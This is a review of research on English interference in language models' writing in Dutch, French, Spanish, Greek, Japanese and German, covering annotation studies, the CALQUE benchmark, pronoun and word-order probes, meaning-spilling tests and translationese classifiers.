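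GPT-4's articles were a few hundred words long, so its 1.3 to 2.3 clear cases per 1,000 words come to roughly one case every one or two articles. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages, both of which depend on a single main annotator per language. It also excludes possible cases, which would make the Dutch figure about three times as high and the French figure six or seven times as high.

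The researchers tentatively conclude that English influenced GPT-4's Dutch more than its French, because a larger share of the passages marked in Dutch were labelled as clear cases of English influence. But the French translator marked many more passages, which lowers the share of any one cause. Per 1,000 words, the French articles had 1.5 to 1.7 clear cases and the Dutch ones 1.3 to 2.3, so neither language has a clearly higher rate. The French articles also had far more possible cases. Because the two languages had different annotators, the study can't show which one English affects more.

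### Words and phrases more than grammar

On average, the translators saw a clear English influence in only 3 percent of grammar and spelling mistakes. GPT-4 made between 5 and 8.4 such mistakes per 1,000 words, depending on the language and prompt. If 3 percent of those showed a clear English influence, there would be one every 4,000 to 7,000 words. Most of its grammar and spelling mistakes must have had other causes, such as gaps in what it had learned about Dutch or French.

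This figure may not include all English influence on sentence structure. The translators had a separate category for strange or wrong constructions, and the researchers do not report how many of those were linked to English. *Je joue le violoncelle*, the English-patterned example from Nakai and colleagues, could reasonably go into either category.

English influence was easier to see in invented words. One article contained *verkeerscongestatie*, apparently meant as "traffic congestion". The first part is correct, because *verkeer* means "traffic" and Dutch often joins the parts of a compound with an *s*. But *congestatie* is not a Dutch word. The Dutch word *congestie* is sometimes the right translation of "congestion", but the usual word for a traffic jam is *file*.

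English influence explains why the model used a word like "congestion", but it doesn't fully explain the form, since a direct adaptation of the English word would have given *congestie*. The extra syllable looks like the common Dutch ending *-atie*, as in *informatie* ("information"). The model may have started with an English expression and then overextended a Dutch pattern, which would make the word partly interference and partly like a learner's developmental error. The three labels cannot record such a mixture.

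The French example, *Si vous ne pouvez pas les battre, alors rejoignez-les*, is a word-for-word version of "if you can't beat them, join them". Every word is French and the grammar is correct, so a test of verb endings or agreement would count the sentence as correct, but French speakers do not normally use this saying. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux found only ten uses of it online. The model could have translated the English saying itself or learned the phrase from one of the few French pages that contain it, which may themselves be translations.

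Zephyr produced by far the most invented words, almost 11 per 1,000 in Dutch, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-4. A model that hasn't learned a Dutch word may produce a Dutch-looking version of the English one instead. The figures fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether Zephyr had learned the correct words.

### The effect of extra training in Dutch

If English patterns appear because a model was trained on too little Dutch, more Dutch training should reduce them. Bram Vanroy, a researcher at KU Leuven, reports in *Language Resources for Dutch Large Language Modelling* (Vanroy, 2023) that Meta's Llama 2 often used English words in Dutch conversations, switched to English after a few sentences or produced text that read like a poor translation. To address this, he trained the model further on Dutch web text.

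GEITje's developers did the same with Mistral 7B, training it on another 10 billion tokens of Dutch, according to *Fietje* (Vanroy, 2024). Zephyr is also based on Mistral, so the two models can be compared by how much Dutch training they had. Zephyr most closely matches the higher-temperature version of GEITje, because both wrote from the long prompt at similar temperatures (0.7 and 0.85).

Zephyr had 59 marks per 1,000 words, about 12 of them clearly linked to English. GEITje had 27, about one of them clearly linked to English. Marks clearly linked to English fell by around 90 percent, and all other marks by around 45 percent. This is consistent with the Dutch training having improved the model's Dutch in general and weakened the influence of English in particular.

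At GEITje's recommended temperature of 0.2, the total number of marks was even lower, but 24 percent of them (30 percent in the study's text) had a clear link to English, the highest share in the table. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux trace this to a few expressions that GEITje repeated in short articles. In one article it wrote "Tour of California", the name of a cycling race, six times, and the translator marked it as English influence each time.

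Suppose an article has eight marks, six for the English name of the race and two for spelling. English then accounts for 75 percent of the marks. Counting the name only once would leave three marks and lower the English share to 33 percent. In a long article with 30 other marks, the share would change much less.

One article can't explain the whole 24 percent, however. If that figure is an average over 50 articles, a single article can raise it by only about two percentage points, so several others must also have had a high share of English. But the two other GEITje settings had shares of only 4 and 6 percent, so the 24 percent probably reflects repetition in a few articles more than a general tendency.

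GEITje's results also benefit from how little it sometimes wrote. Of its 150 articles, 28 had fewer than 50 words, and it often repeated or rephrased the headline. Journalists had written the headlines, so copying them was a safe way to produce correct Dutch. GEITje also made more spelling mistakes than GPT-4, and almost none had a link to English, so they lowered the English share of its errors.

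Zephyr and GEITje differ in more than their Dutch training. Zephyr's developers used English examples to teach it to hold conversations, which may have made it more likely to answer in English. According to Vanroy, GEITje's chat version learned from conversations translated from English. His own Dutch version of Llama 2 also learned from translated examples, which GPT-3.5 produced and nobody checked by hand. A model can therefore learn English-like Dutch from the training meant to adapt it to Dutch. In place of one article, GEITje replied in correct Dutch that it could not help because it was an assistant that did not speak Dutch. It may have learned that answer from a translated conversation.

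A later test of Dutch vocabulary gives mixed support for extra training. *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses puzzles with three clues that all lead to the same Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* is a football coach's surname, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, and the word for a lawyer. The connection disappears in English, so a model can't solve the puzzle by translating it, and it has to come up with the word without a list of options.

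| Model | Extra Dutch training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 5.1% |
| GEITje 7B Ultra | Yes, from Mistral 7B | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 14.2% |
| ChocoLlama 3 8B Instruct | Yes, from Llama 3 8B | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 15.6% |

GEITje solved almost three times as many puzzles as Mistral, but ChocoLlama's small gain over Llama 3 was not statistically significant. Llama 3 probably had less to gain from extra training in Dutch, because it already solved as many puzzles as GEITje without it. Gemma 3 did slightly better than either Dutch model with about half as many parameters. Vanroy saw the same trend in 2024, when new multilingual models overtook older, larger ones specially trained in Dutch. However, the puzzles measure knowledge of Dutch words, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether English influenced the model unless someone examines what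 it wrote.

### English words that people use too

An anglicism is a word, phrase or construction taken from English. Many anglicisms are part of ordinary Dutch and French, although language guides often list anglicisms as mistakes. For example, a model that writes *line-up* in a Dutch article about a festival is using a word that many Dutch speakers also use.

The headlines in the prompts contained some English words. Belgian journalists had written *hype*, *line-up* and *spikes* at VRT, and *cash* and *deepfakes* at RTBF. If a model repeated one of these words in its article, the English came from the prompt.

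Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux partly accounted for this by recording whether native speakers generally use each English word. About 75 percent of the marked English words in Zephyr's articles and GPT-4's French ones were not in general use, compared with only 16 percent in GPT-4's and GEITje's Dutch articles. An English word is therefore stronger evidence of interference in GPT-4's French than in its Dutch, although the Dutch articles contained more English words.

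The translators did not annotate the original VRT and RTBF articles, so the study lacks a human baseline. They also knew they were looking for English influence in machine-written text, which could have made them more suspicious of expressions they would have accepted from a journalist. The researchers could have avoided both problems by mixing the journalists' articles with the models' and hiding which was which. If the journalists' articles had also contained an average of 0.5 to 1 clear cases each, GPT-4's result would show no unusual influence of English.

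Studies of human language give only a rough idea of that baseline. Elchacar (2022) cites research by the linguist Shana Poplack on French conversations in Ottawa and Hull, a Canadian region where many people speak both French and English. Anglicisms made up less than 1 percent of the data. In GPT-4's French articles, the translator marked about 1.2 English words or phrases per 1,000 words, or 0.12 percent. English words were clearly rare in GPT-4's French, but the comparison is loose because people speak more informally than they write news and the two projects counted English words differently.

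A baseline would also need to be recent. *Aantal anglicismen flink gegroeid*, an article from the Dutch language society Onze Taal, reports that the number of anglicisms in Dutch has grown considerably. Its opening sentences deliberately use many of them, including *upset*, *concern* and *overrated*. If the same sentences had appeared in an article by GPT-4, a translator might have marked nearly every line.

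Programs can help count anglicisms. *Observatorio Lazaro* (2026) describes a database that automatically collects them from the Spanish press. The program sometimes mislabels foreign names or words from other languages, such as *bratwurst*, as anglicisms. It detects borrowed English words, so it would miss a translated saying like the French version of "if you can't beat them, join them". Finding those still takes a reader who knows both languages or an automatic measure of translated-sounding text, such as the one in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026).

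Differences between varieties of Dutch could also distort the results. Most Dutch text online comes from the Netherlands. The linguist Marten van der Meulen notes in *It's all Double Dutch to ChatGPT* (The Low Countries, 2026) that eighteen of the twenty largest websites used to train Dutch chatbots have Dutch addresses and two have Belgian ones. A translator who mainly works with Belgian Dutch could find an expression strange simply because it is typical of the Netherlands. Such expressions would raise the number of strangely used words even though English had not influenced them.

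Evidence from Quebec suggests that a model can also learn anglicisms without learning English. *QFrCoLA* (2025) trained three models to judge whether Quebec French sentences were acceptable. Of four categories, the models did worst on anglicisms, even though two of the three were built on models trained only on French. The researchers suggest that the French-only models treated anglicisms as normal because they had seen many in French web pages, and that knowledge of English led the multilingual model to assign such sentences a higher probability. They did not test either explanation, but the French-only models act as a rough monolingual control. Because these models also had difficulty with anglicisms, a multilingual model's tolerance of them does not have to come from English text.

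### Newer models

GPT-4, Zephyr and GEITje are old models, and newer ones have clearly improved in Dutch vocabulary. GPT-4o solved 56.3 percent of the puzzles by van Noord and Voors, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved 88.8 percent. Native speakers averaged 54 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its score by reasoning at length before answering, but it still solved 69.9 percent without doing so. A model with this vocabulary should be much less likely to invent a word like *verkeerscongestatie*. It could still use an English turn of phrase even when its vocabulary includes a better Dutch one, which the puzzles do not test.

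Small models still perform worse in French than in English. Knowles, Azadi and colleagues, in *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML*, asked three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same 104 questions in both languages about Canadian rules on subjects such as vaccination, winter tires and driving licenses. Human annotators compared the answers with official sources. Of the 312 answers in each language, 62 in English and 39 in French were complete and free of errors, while 137 in English and 175 in French were both incomplete and wrong. Translating the French questions into English, and the answers back into French, narrowed the gap.

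These were factual errors, such as the wrong age for a vaccine, which can appear in perfectly natural French. Using machine translation would make the facts more accurate but could make the French more like English. The annotators also had an easier question to answer than the translators in Belgium, because facts can be checked against official sources and no comparable source shows whether a French phrase came from English. Pairs of annotators reached an average kappa of 0.65 on whether a French reply contained a factual error and 0.77 on whether it contained the correct facts.

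Rigouts Terryn, now at the Université de Montréal, has funding from 2025 to 2027 for a project on English bias in language models and its effect on translation. The comparison by dominant language could also include GPT-NL, a Dutch-built model that a few selected users were testing in 2026, according to The Low Countries. Its articles would be most informative alongside those of an English-dominant model of similar size, with human articles on the same stories mixed in.

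## Sentence patterns and word meanings carried over from another language

Translators looking for English influence in GPT-4's Dutch and French articles had to judge case by case what had caused an odd phrase. Researchers can avoid much of that judgment by choosing an English pattern in advance and measuring how strongly models favor it in another language. Two studies have done this with sentence patterns and one with word meanings. The best evidence comes from a test in Japanese, where models were worse at rejecting patterns copied from English than patterns copied from five other languages.

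### Optional pronouns in Spanish

English speakers have to include the pronoun in "I ate yesterday". Spanish speakers can say *yo comí ayer* or *comí ayer*, but usually leave the pronoun out. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2023) used this choice in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, which seems to be the first controlled test of English influence on a multilingual model's grammar.

Researchers compared multilingual BERT, a Google model that analyzes text rather than writing it, with BETO, a similar model trained only on Spanish. According to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, Google trained multilingual BERT on the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias. Google sampled the larger Wikipedias less heavily, but English remained the most frequent language.

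The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, the same collection of grammatically labeled text that Jumelet and colleagues used. In 283 of them, the subject was a pronoun, as in *Yo volveré para averiguarlo* ("I will return to find out"). Another 2,656 had no subject, as in *Habita en Perú* ("lives in Peru"). The researchers left out sentences where Spanish allows no choice, such as those with *hay* ("there is"). They used only naturally occurring sentences because adding or deleting pronouns by program would often have produced awkward Spanish. As a result, the two groups are not minimal pairs.

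BERT models predict a word from the words on both sides of it, and there is no standard way to get the probability of a whole sentence from them. The researchers therefore took the model's score for a single word in each sentence, the main verb. They divided the average score in one group by the average score in the other:

r = average score with a pronoun / average score without a pronoun

If r is higher for multilingual BERT than for BETO, multilingual BERT favors the English-like option more than BETO does. The invented scores below show what the ratio adds.

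| Model | With pronoun | Without pronoun | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-only model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Weaker model with the same preference | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Weaker model that leans toward pronouns | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

The second model gives every verb half the probability that the first does, but its ratio is the same. In a test with one correct and one incorrect option, it would probably make more mistakes, and a researcher would have trouble telling whether English had caused them. When both options are correct, neither choice is a mistake, so a difference in the ratio shows a change of preference, and the researchers can check whether the change is towards English.

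An earlier student project shows why raw scores are not enough to tell whether a model is biased against dropped pronouns. Lopez, in *Does Multilingual BERT Have an English Accent?*, scored only sentences without a pronoun, and BETO's scores were ten to a hundred times higher than multilingual BERT's. The missing pronouns could explain the gap, but multilingual BERT also chooses among 105,879 tokens, compared with 31,002 for BETO, so it may give a lower probability to almost any Spanish word.

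Papadimitriou and colleagues still found a difference with the ratio, which was significantly higher for multilingual BERT than for BETO (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). They show the ratios only in a bar chart, without printing the values, so the exact size of the difference is not published.

The researchers treat the scores as probabilities but describe them as logits, the raw numbers a model calculates before converting them to probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns a ratio of 12 to 10 into 22 to 20. If the researchers divided raw logits, part of the difference between the models could come from their internal scales. The researchers also do not mention hiding the verb from the model before scoring it, and a model that can see the verb has a much easier task.

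### Word order in Greek, and the limits of one pair of models

For Greek, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked at the order of subject and verb. English almost always puts the subject first, while Greek speakers can put either first, depending on what they want to emphasize. They collected 1,446 sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first, and this time scored whichever of the two words came first. Multilingual BERT again leaned more toward the English-like order than GreekBERT, the monolingual control, did, and the difference was again significant.

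The Spanish result is stronger evidence of English influence than the Greek result. In the Greek sample, 77 percent of the sentences already had the English-like order, so a model that had learned Greek poorly might overuse that order without any influence from English, much as human learners overextend a rule. In the Spanish sample, only about 10 percent of the sentences had a pronoun, so overusing the most common pattern would make a model's Spanish less like English.

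A weak model could still favor Spanish subject pronouns for another reason. *Yo* shows that the verb must be in the first person, which makes *volveré* easier to predict. If multilingual BERT depends on such clues more than BETO does, its ratio would be higher even if it had never seen English.

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about word order. The 68 single-language Goldfish models it covers did equally well whatever a language's basic word order when trained on 5 megabytes of text. With more text, they did better in languages that, like English, use subject-verb-object order. This advantage was more closely associated with the amount and quality of text available in each language than with word order itself. The paper compares languages rather than two orders within Greek, but it shows that an apparent preference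 for English-like order can develop in models trained on only one language.

Multilingual BERT also differs from BETO in its other training languages and its Spanish text. It learned from over a hundred other languages, including French and German, which normally require subject pronouns too, so its accent could come partly from them. Its Spanish text was less varied and came entirely from Wikipedia, where editors often translate articles from English. Papadimitriou and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a dominant language from that of limited or translated text. Testing a second multilingual model, trained without English, would have helped, since it should favor pronouns less if English is responsible.

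Both models are also small and old, and they do not write text, so their results do not show whether a chatbot uses too many pronouns when it writes Spanish. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) leaves the same question about Chinese, which also drops pronouns, to future work.

### How CALQUE's sentences were chosen

Nakai and colleagues tested much newer models on 5,583 sentence pairs. Their test, CALQUE, covers English, French, German, Swedish, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, but not Spanish or Dutch. In each pair, one sentence follows the pattern native speakers prefer and the other copies a pattern from another language.

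| Language of the sentences | Source of the copied pattern | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| French, German, Swedish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese | English | 2,671 |
| English | Each of those six languages | 1,660 |
| Japanese | French, German, Swedish, Portuguese, Chinese | 1,252 |

The researchers looked for patterns in learner writing from Lang-8, a website where native speakers correct learners' sentences. They grouped English speakers' mistakes by the kind of correction, then ran a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, on the sentences. They gave priority to the groups where the model most often ranked the learner's version above the correction. From these they picked productive patterns that plausibly reversed in English.

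The final set covers body parts ("I brushed my teeth"), everyday activities ("play the piano") and the senses ("it smells like garlic"). The team wrote versions of 58 meanings from scratch, then had GPT-5.1 draft the rest of the 669. It often failed to copy a foreign pattern accurately, so the team corrected many of its sentences before native speakers made the final corrections. The native speakers also recorded whether they preferred the normal version strongly, weakly or not at all, and the test includes only pairs where they preferred it.

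For body parts, French tends to use an article where English uses "my". Two native speakers chose each French sentence on the left below, but most of the 28 models that the researchers class as English-centric scored the copy higher. These pairs are among those that models failed most often.

| Preferred French | Copied from English | Meaning | Models favoring the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J'avais une crampe à la jambe* | *J'avais une crampe dans ma jambe* | "I had a cramp in my leg" | 25 of 28 |
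| *J'avais une mouche dans l'œil* | *J'avais une mouche dans mon œil* | "I had a fly in my eye" | 22 of 28 |
| *Je me suis coupé les cheveux* | *J'ai coupé mes cheveux* | "I cut my hair" | 19 of 28 |

None of the copies breaks a basic rule of French grammar. A model might still prefer a copy without accepting it, for example by rating *dans ma jambe* slightly higher but judging it odd when asked directly. Some evidence suggests that models also have trouble with anglicisms when asked directly, at least in Quebec French. In *QFrCoLA*, six large models judged whether sentences were acceptable and did worse on anglicisms than on the other kinds of sentence, although the anglicism category had the fewest examples.

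### Failure rates in seven languages

A model fails a CALQUE pair if it gives the copied version a higher SLOR, the probability score that corrects for length and word frequency. Nakai and colleagues tested 39 models, including 11 whose developers concentrated more on another language. The table gives failure rates for eight models without chat training. A model that guessed at random would fail about 50 percent of the pairs.

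| Model | Emphasis | English | French | German | Swedish | Chinese | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | English | 5.1 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
| Apertus 70B | English, many others | 7.5 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 61.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | English, European languages | 6.4 | 21.8 | 45.9 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Lucie 7B | French and English | 5.5 | 28.3 | 37.4 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
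| LLM-jp 3 172B | Japanese and English | 6.0 | 34.8 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 65.9 |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 with extra Japanese | 6.2 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Chinese Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 with extra Chinese | 4.4 | 24.3 | 62.9 | 54.1 | 41.2 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Manacá 1B | Brazilian Portuguese | 18.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 73.9 | 60.1 | 52.0 |

Gemma failed 5 percent of the English pairs, about 19 percent of the 523 French pairs and 57 percent of the Portuguese pairs. A model that had simply learned too little Portuguese should fail about half the pairs by guessing, so a rate well above half means that models are biased toward the copied version.

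Bigger models did not do noticeably better, though they did on the agreement pairs of Jumelet and colleagues. More training in the target language sometimes helped. Swallow and Chinese Llama 2 started from the same English-dominant model, but Swallow was trained further on Japanese and Chinese Llama 2 on Chinese. Swallow's failure rate was 26 points lower than Chinese Llama 2's in Japanese and 13 points higher in Chinese. Swallow and LLM-jp 3 172B each failed fewer Japanese pairs than any of the 28 English-centric models. Even the small Manacá failed fewer Portuguese pairs than any English-centric model without chat training.

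French does not follow this pattern. Lucie, whose developers emphasized French, failed more French pairs than Gemma, Apertus or EuroLLM. Lucie is much smaller than the versions of those models in the table, but the smallest EuroLLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did better, at 24.5 percent. If English dominance were the main cause of the French failures, Lucie should have had an advantage.

Chat versions need separate treatment. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model failed 6.2 percent of the English pairs before chat training and 52.8 percent after it. The chat version can surely still produce simple English sentences such as "I play the cello", so the probabilities it assigns to isolated sentences are probably no longer a good guide to its knowledge after training on conversations.

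### Why the gap between English and other languages is partly artificial

English-centric models fail far fewer pairs in English than in any other language, but several features of the test widen this gap. One is that native speakers had clearer preferences in English, where they strongly preferred the normal version in 86 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent in French and 54 to 60 percent in the other five languages. Of the six non-English languages, French has the clearest preferences and the lowest failure rates. Many Portuguese failures concern pairs such as *Eu lavei o rosto* and *Eu lavei meu rosto* ("I washed my face"), where one of two native speakers had only a weak preference. When Nakai and colleagues looked separately at pairs with strong preferences, English-centric models still did significantly better in English.

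The researchers also favored patterns that a multilingual model had got wrong in French, Japanese and the other non-English languages, but they did not select the English sentences for difficulty in the same way. This biases the comparison against the other languages, and the failure rates do not show how often models would copy English in ordinary writing.

Sentence length may matter as well. All 28 English-centric models preferred the Chinese for "I scratched my back" to the more natural "I scratched back". The version with "my" is longer in both languages, so a score that favored longer sentences would favor the right version in English and the wrong one in Chinese, even without any influence from English. SLOR could do this because it divides by the number of tokens, which means an extra word that is easy to predict, such as "my", can raise the average. The researchers found a similar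 gap with another score, but that score also divides by length. Length can't explain every failure, since the copied French sentence about cutting hair is shorter than the normal one.

### Is English a stronger source than other languages?

Nakai and colleagues avoided the comparison between languages with 1,252 extra Japanese pairs, which keep the language and meaning the same and change only the language the pattern was copied from. For the same event, one pair might set the normal Japanese sentence against a version that follows English, and another might set it against a version that follows French. A general weakness in Japanese would affect both comparisons.

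Models were better at rejecting patterns from the other five languages, taken together, than patterns from English, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). This is what one would expect if the dominant training language had a special influence. The researchers used only meanings for which their Japanese annotator strongly preferred the normal sentence to both copies.

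This evidence is not conclusive, because "strongly preferred" can mean that the alternative is clumsy or that it is impossible. *Watashi wa watashi no senaka o kaita*, which copies "I scratched my back", repeats "I" in a way that Japanese speakers avoid but easily understand. A copy of a French or German reflexive could be much stranger, which would make it easier for models to reject. The selection of patterns may also contribute, since the researchers started from English-like sentences that a model tended to accept but did not filter the French or German patterns this way. Japanese pages translated from English could also have made the English patterns familiar to the models.

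A second target language would help answer these objections. French would be a good choice because its speakers had clear preferences, and native speakers agreed on the direction in 98 percent of a sample. If models also accepted English patterns in French more readily than German or Portuguese ones, an accident of Japanese grammar would be a less likely explanation.

### Five meanings for one word

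English could also affect the meanings models assign to words. "Grip" can refer to a hold on a rope or an understanding of a theory. The Spanish *agarre* covers the physical hold, but Spanish speakers don't normally use it for understanding. Asked for five meanings of *agarre*, GPT-4o included "understanding of a concept" and gave the example *Tiene un buen agarre de las teorías matemáticas avanzadas* ("She has a good grip of advanced mathematical theories"). The sentence is grammatical Spanish, but a Spanish speaker would more likely write *dominio* ("command").

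Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) present the example in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* and call this kind of error "language spilling". They tested 16 models in nine languages: Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, German, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They took 100 English words with especially many meanings, such as "head", "line" and "case", and had GPT-4o give one translation of each word in every language. The models then had to list exactly five meanings of the translated word, with three example sentences for each, following instructions in the same language as the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each meaning with a dictionary of that language and marked it valid or invalid.

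The spilling rate is the share of invalid meanings. The table gives it for six of the models in four languages, with the average for all 16 models.

| Model | Spanish | Portuguese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 35.4% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47.0% | 22.0% | 17.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 18.6% | 17.4% | 19.2% |
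| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 19.4% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 34.4% | 17.2% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Average of 16 models | 40.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

Across all nine languages, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 41 percent, and Apertus the lowest, 20 percent. Apertus was trained on an unusually large share of non-English text, but one model is too few to show that this explains its lower rate.

Despite its name, the "spilling rate" counts every invalid meaning, whatever the cause. Requiring exactly five meanings also guarantees some errors. If a dictionary lists only three meanings for a Spanish word, even a perfect speaker of Spanish has to invent two and gets a rate of 40 percent. Badanin and colleagues accept this and present the rate as a way of ranking models rather than as a measure of English influence. They argue that a stronger model will list more real meanings before it runs out.

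The average error rate in Spanish is about twice that in Portuguese, a close relative, and even higher than Hindi's 32 percent. The researchers suggest that differences in training text, more borrowing of English meanings in modern Spanish, or gaps in their Spanish dictionary could explain this. The dictionary seems the most likely explanation, because DeepSeek R1 made half as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B in French and German but did no better in Spanish. When strong and weak models all score badly in one well-resourced language, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the dictionary or GPT-4o's translations.

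To estimate how many errors came from English, the researchers took the meanings that Llama models had got wrong, translated them into English and checked them against the dictionary entry for the original English word. About 70 percent were valid meanings of that word. For *agarre*, for example, "understanding of a concept" would count because it is a meaning of "grip". The result fits English interference, but the researchers chose the words for their many English meanings, so even an invented meaning has a good chance of matching one. Checking the same errors against the German or French equivalents would have shown whether English matches better. The 70 percent also applies only to Llama models, which may be more English-dominant than others in the test.

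Some errors the paper reports do not match any English meaning. Llama 3.1 8B used *pasaje* ("passage") to mean a stage in a process, and the researchers note that "passage" does not mean this in English either.

The automatic judge adds more uncertainty. Gemini agreed with native speakers about 77 percent of the time, and the nearly one quarter of meanings on which it disagreed is a larger share than it marked as invalid in French or German. Replacing Gemini with another judge hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. But the judges agreed with one another more often (85 to 93 percent) than with people, which suggests that they share some mistakes.

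### The three studies on Jarvis's tests

In *Methodological rigor in the study of transfer*, Jarvis asked for evidence of similarity within a group, difference between groups and a match with the first language. Each of the three studies meets a different part of this standard.

| Study | Control without English | Comparison by dominant language | Sources other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Yes, one model each for Spanish and Greek | No | No |
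| Nakai and colleagues | No | Partly, with 11 models | Yes, five, in Japanese |
| Badanin and colleagues | No | No | No |

Of the three studies, only the pronoun study has a monolingual control. It can show that a multilingual model differs from a Spanish one in the direction of English, but not that English, rather than another language, causes the difference. Only CALQUE varies the language the pattern comes from, so only it can show that English is a stronger source than other languages. CALQUE also confirms that most models handle the English construction correctly, which the other two studies assume. The study of word meanings shows only that many errors match English.

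CALQUE also provides some evidence from comparing groups of models. The English-centric models tended to find the same pairs easy or hard, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 between models. Correlations between English-centric models and the others were only 0.36 to 0.64. This pattern is what Jarvis's first two tests require. But the models in the second group have different main languages, and several are small or old, so they would agree less with the rest in any case. They are also not free of English, since all but a few of the 11 did about as well on the English pairs as the English-centric models.

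Researchers could add the missing control to CALQUE by scoring the 523 French pairs with the single-language French Goldfish model, which would need no further training.

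## Model text that reads like a translation

CALQUE can detect only the English patterns its makers chose. Translated text also differs from original text in ways that a single sentence rarely shows, such as how often common words appear, but a program can measure these differences over longer passages. One such program classed 60.2 percent of German passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6 percent of those by Llama 3.3 70B as translations, although both models had written directly in German. The models may in effect translate from English, or they may imitate translated German in their training text. Several experiments show that models imitate translations, but none rules out a direct influence of English as well.

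### A program that recognizes translations

Valentini, Wright and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), trained a separate classifier for each of five languages. For German, Spanish and Greek, they used debates from the European Parliament. Half of the passages were originally in the target language, and the other half were human translations from English. The German and Spanish classifiers, each trained on 6,400 passages of about 2,000 tokens, correctly labeled 99.8 percent of new human passages as original or translated.

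The classifiers use the form of a text and ignore its topic. Their features include the variety of the vocabulary, the average length of words and sentences, and the frequency of pronouns and punctuation marks. They also count individual function words (small grammatical words such as "the" or "also") and short sequences of word types, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. Each classifier is a support vector machine, which in this case adds up weighted features:

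score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the value of one feature in the passage, each w is the weight the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. A positive score means "translated". In German, the feature with the largest weight (−0.327) is the frequency of *auch* ("also"), so frequent use of *auch* makes a passage look original. German speakers also use *auch* for emphasis where English has no equivalent, which probably explains why translators from English use it less. *Äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200 and makes a passage look translated. Gemini and Llama mostly avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators.

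Machine-written text might differ from human text for reasons unrelated to translation, so the researchers added controls. They had Google Translate, Gemini and Llama translate human speeches to check that classifiers trained only on human translations would also recognize machine translations. They also had Gemini and Llama write in English, where interference from English should not appear. The table compares text the models wrote directly with text they translated.

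| Text | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| German, written directly | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| German, translated from human speeches | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish, written directly | 56.6% | 34.7% |
| Spanish, translated from human speeches | 99.6% | 95.3% |

The two models averaged 45.7 percent for text they wrote directly in Spanish. If they had written each speech in English and then translated it as they translate a given text, the rates should have been close to 100 percent. The results count against the most literal version of the idea that models translate from English, but not against a weaker version.

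The classifier also labeled some of the models' English passages as translated, so part of the effect may come from machine writing in general. Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller set of speeches by confirmed native speakers. The classifier then found almost no signs of translation in the models' English, but it still found more in their German, by a margin of 18 to 26 percent.

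The prompts may have contributed to that difference. Each model received the first sentence of a speech and had to continue it in the same style. The speeches were originally in English, so the German and Spanish versions of these sentences were translations. Native speakers reworded the instructions to keep them from sounding translated, but left the opening sentences unchanged. A model that followed its instructions well would therefore imitate a translated sentence when writing in German and an original one when writing in English.

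The Spanish classifier could also miss some English influence because frequent use of *el* ("the") makes it more likely to label a passage as translated. English could lead a model to leave out Spanish articles, which would make its text look more like original Spanish to this classifier. Llama used *el* less than half as often as Gemini or the human speakers did. The researchers suspect that this explains why, oddly, the classifier labeled the text Llama wrote directly in Spanish as translated more often than the text it wrote in English and Google Translate put into Spanish.

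### Lower rates in Greek and Pashto

Both models' text read like a translation less often in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. If English influence grew stronger as training text became scarcer, this should have happened more often in Greek than in German, and most often in Pashto, which has very little text online.

Valentini and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Greek and Pashto may have less translated text for models to learn from. Both languages also allow very flexible word order, so an English order is less likely to stand out. Finally, German and Spanish resemble English more closely, which could make English patterns harder for a model to avoid.

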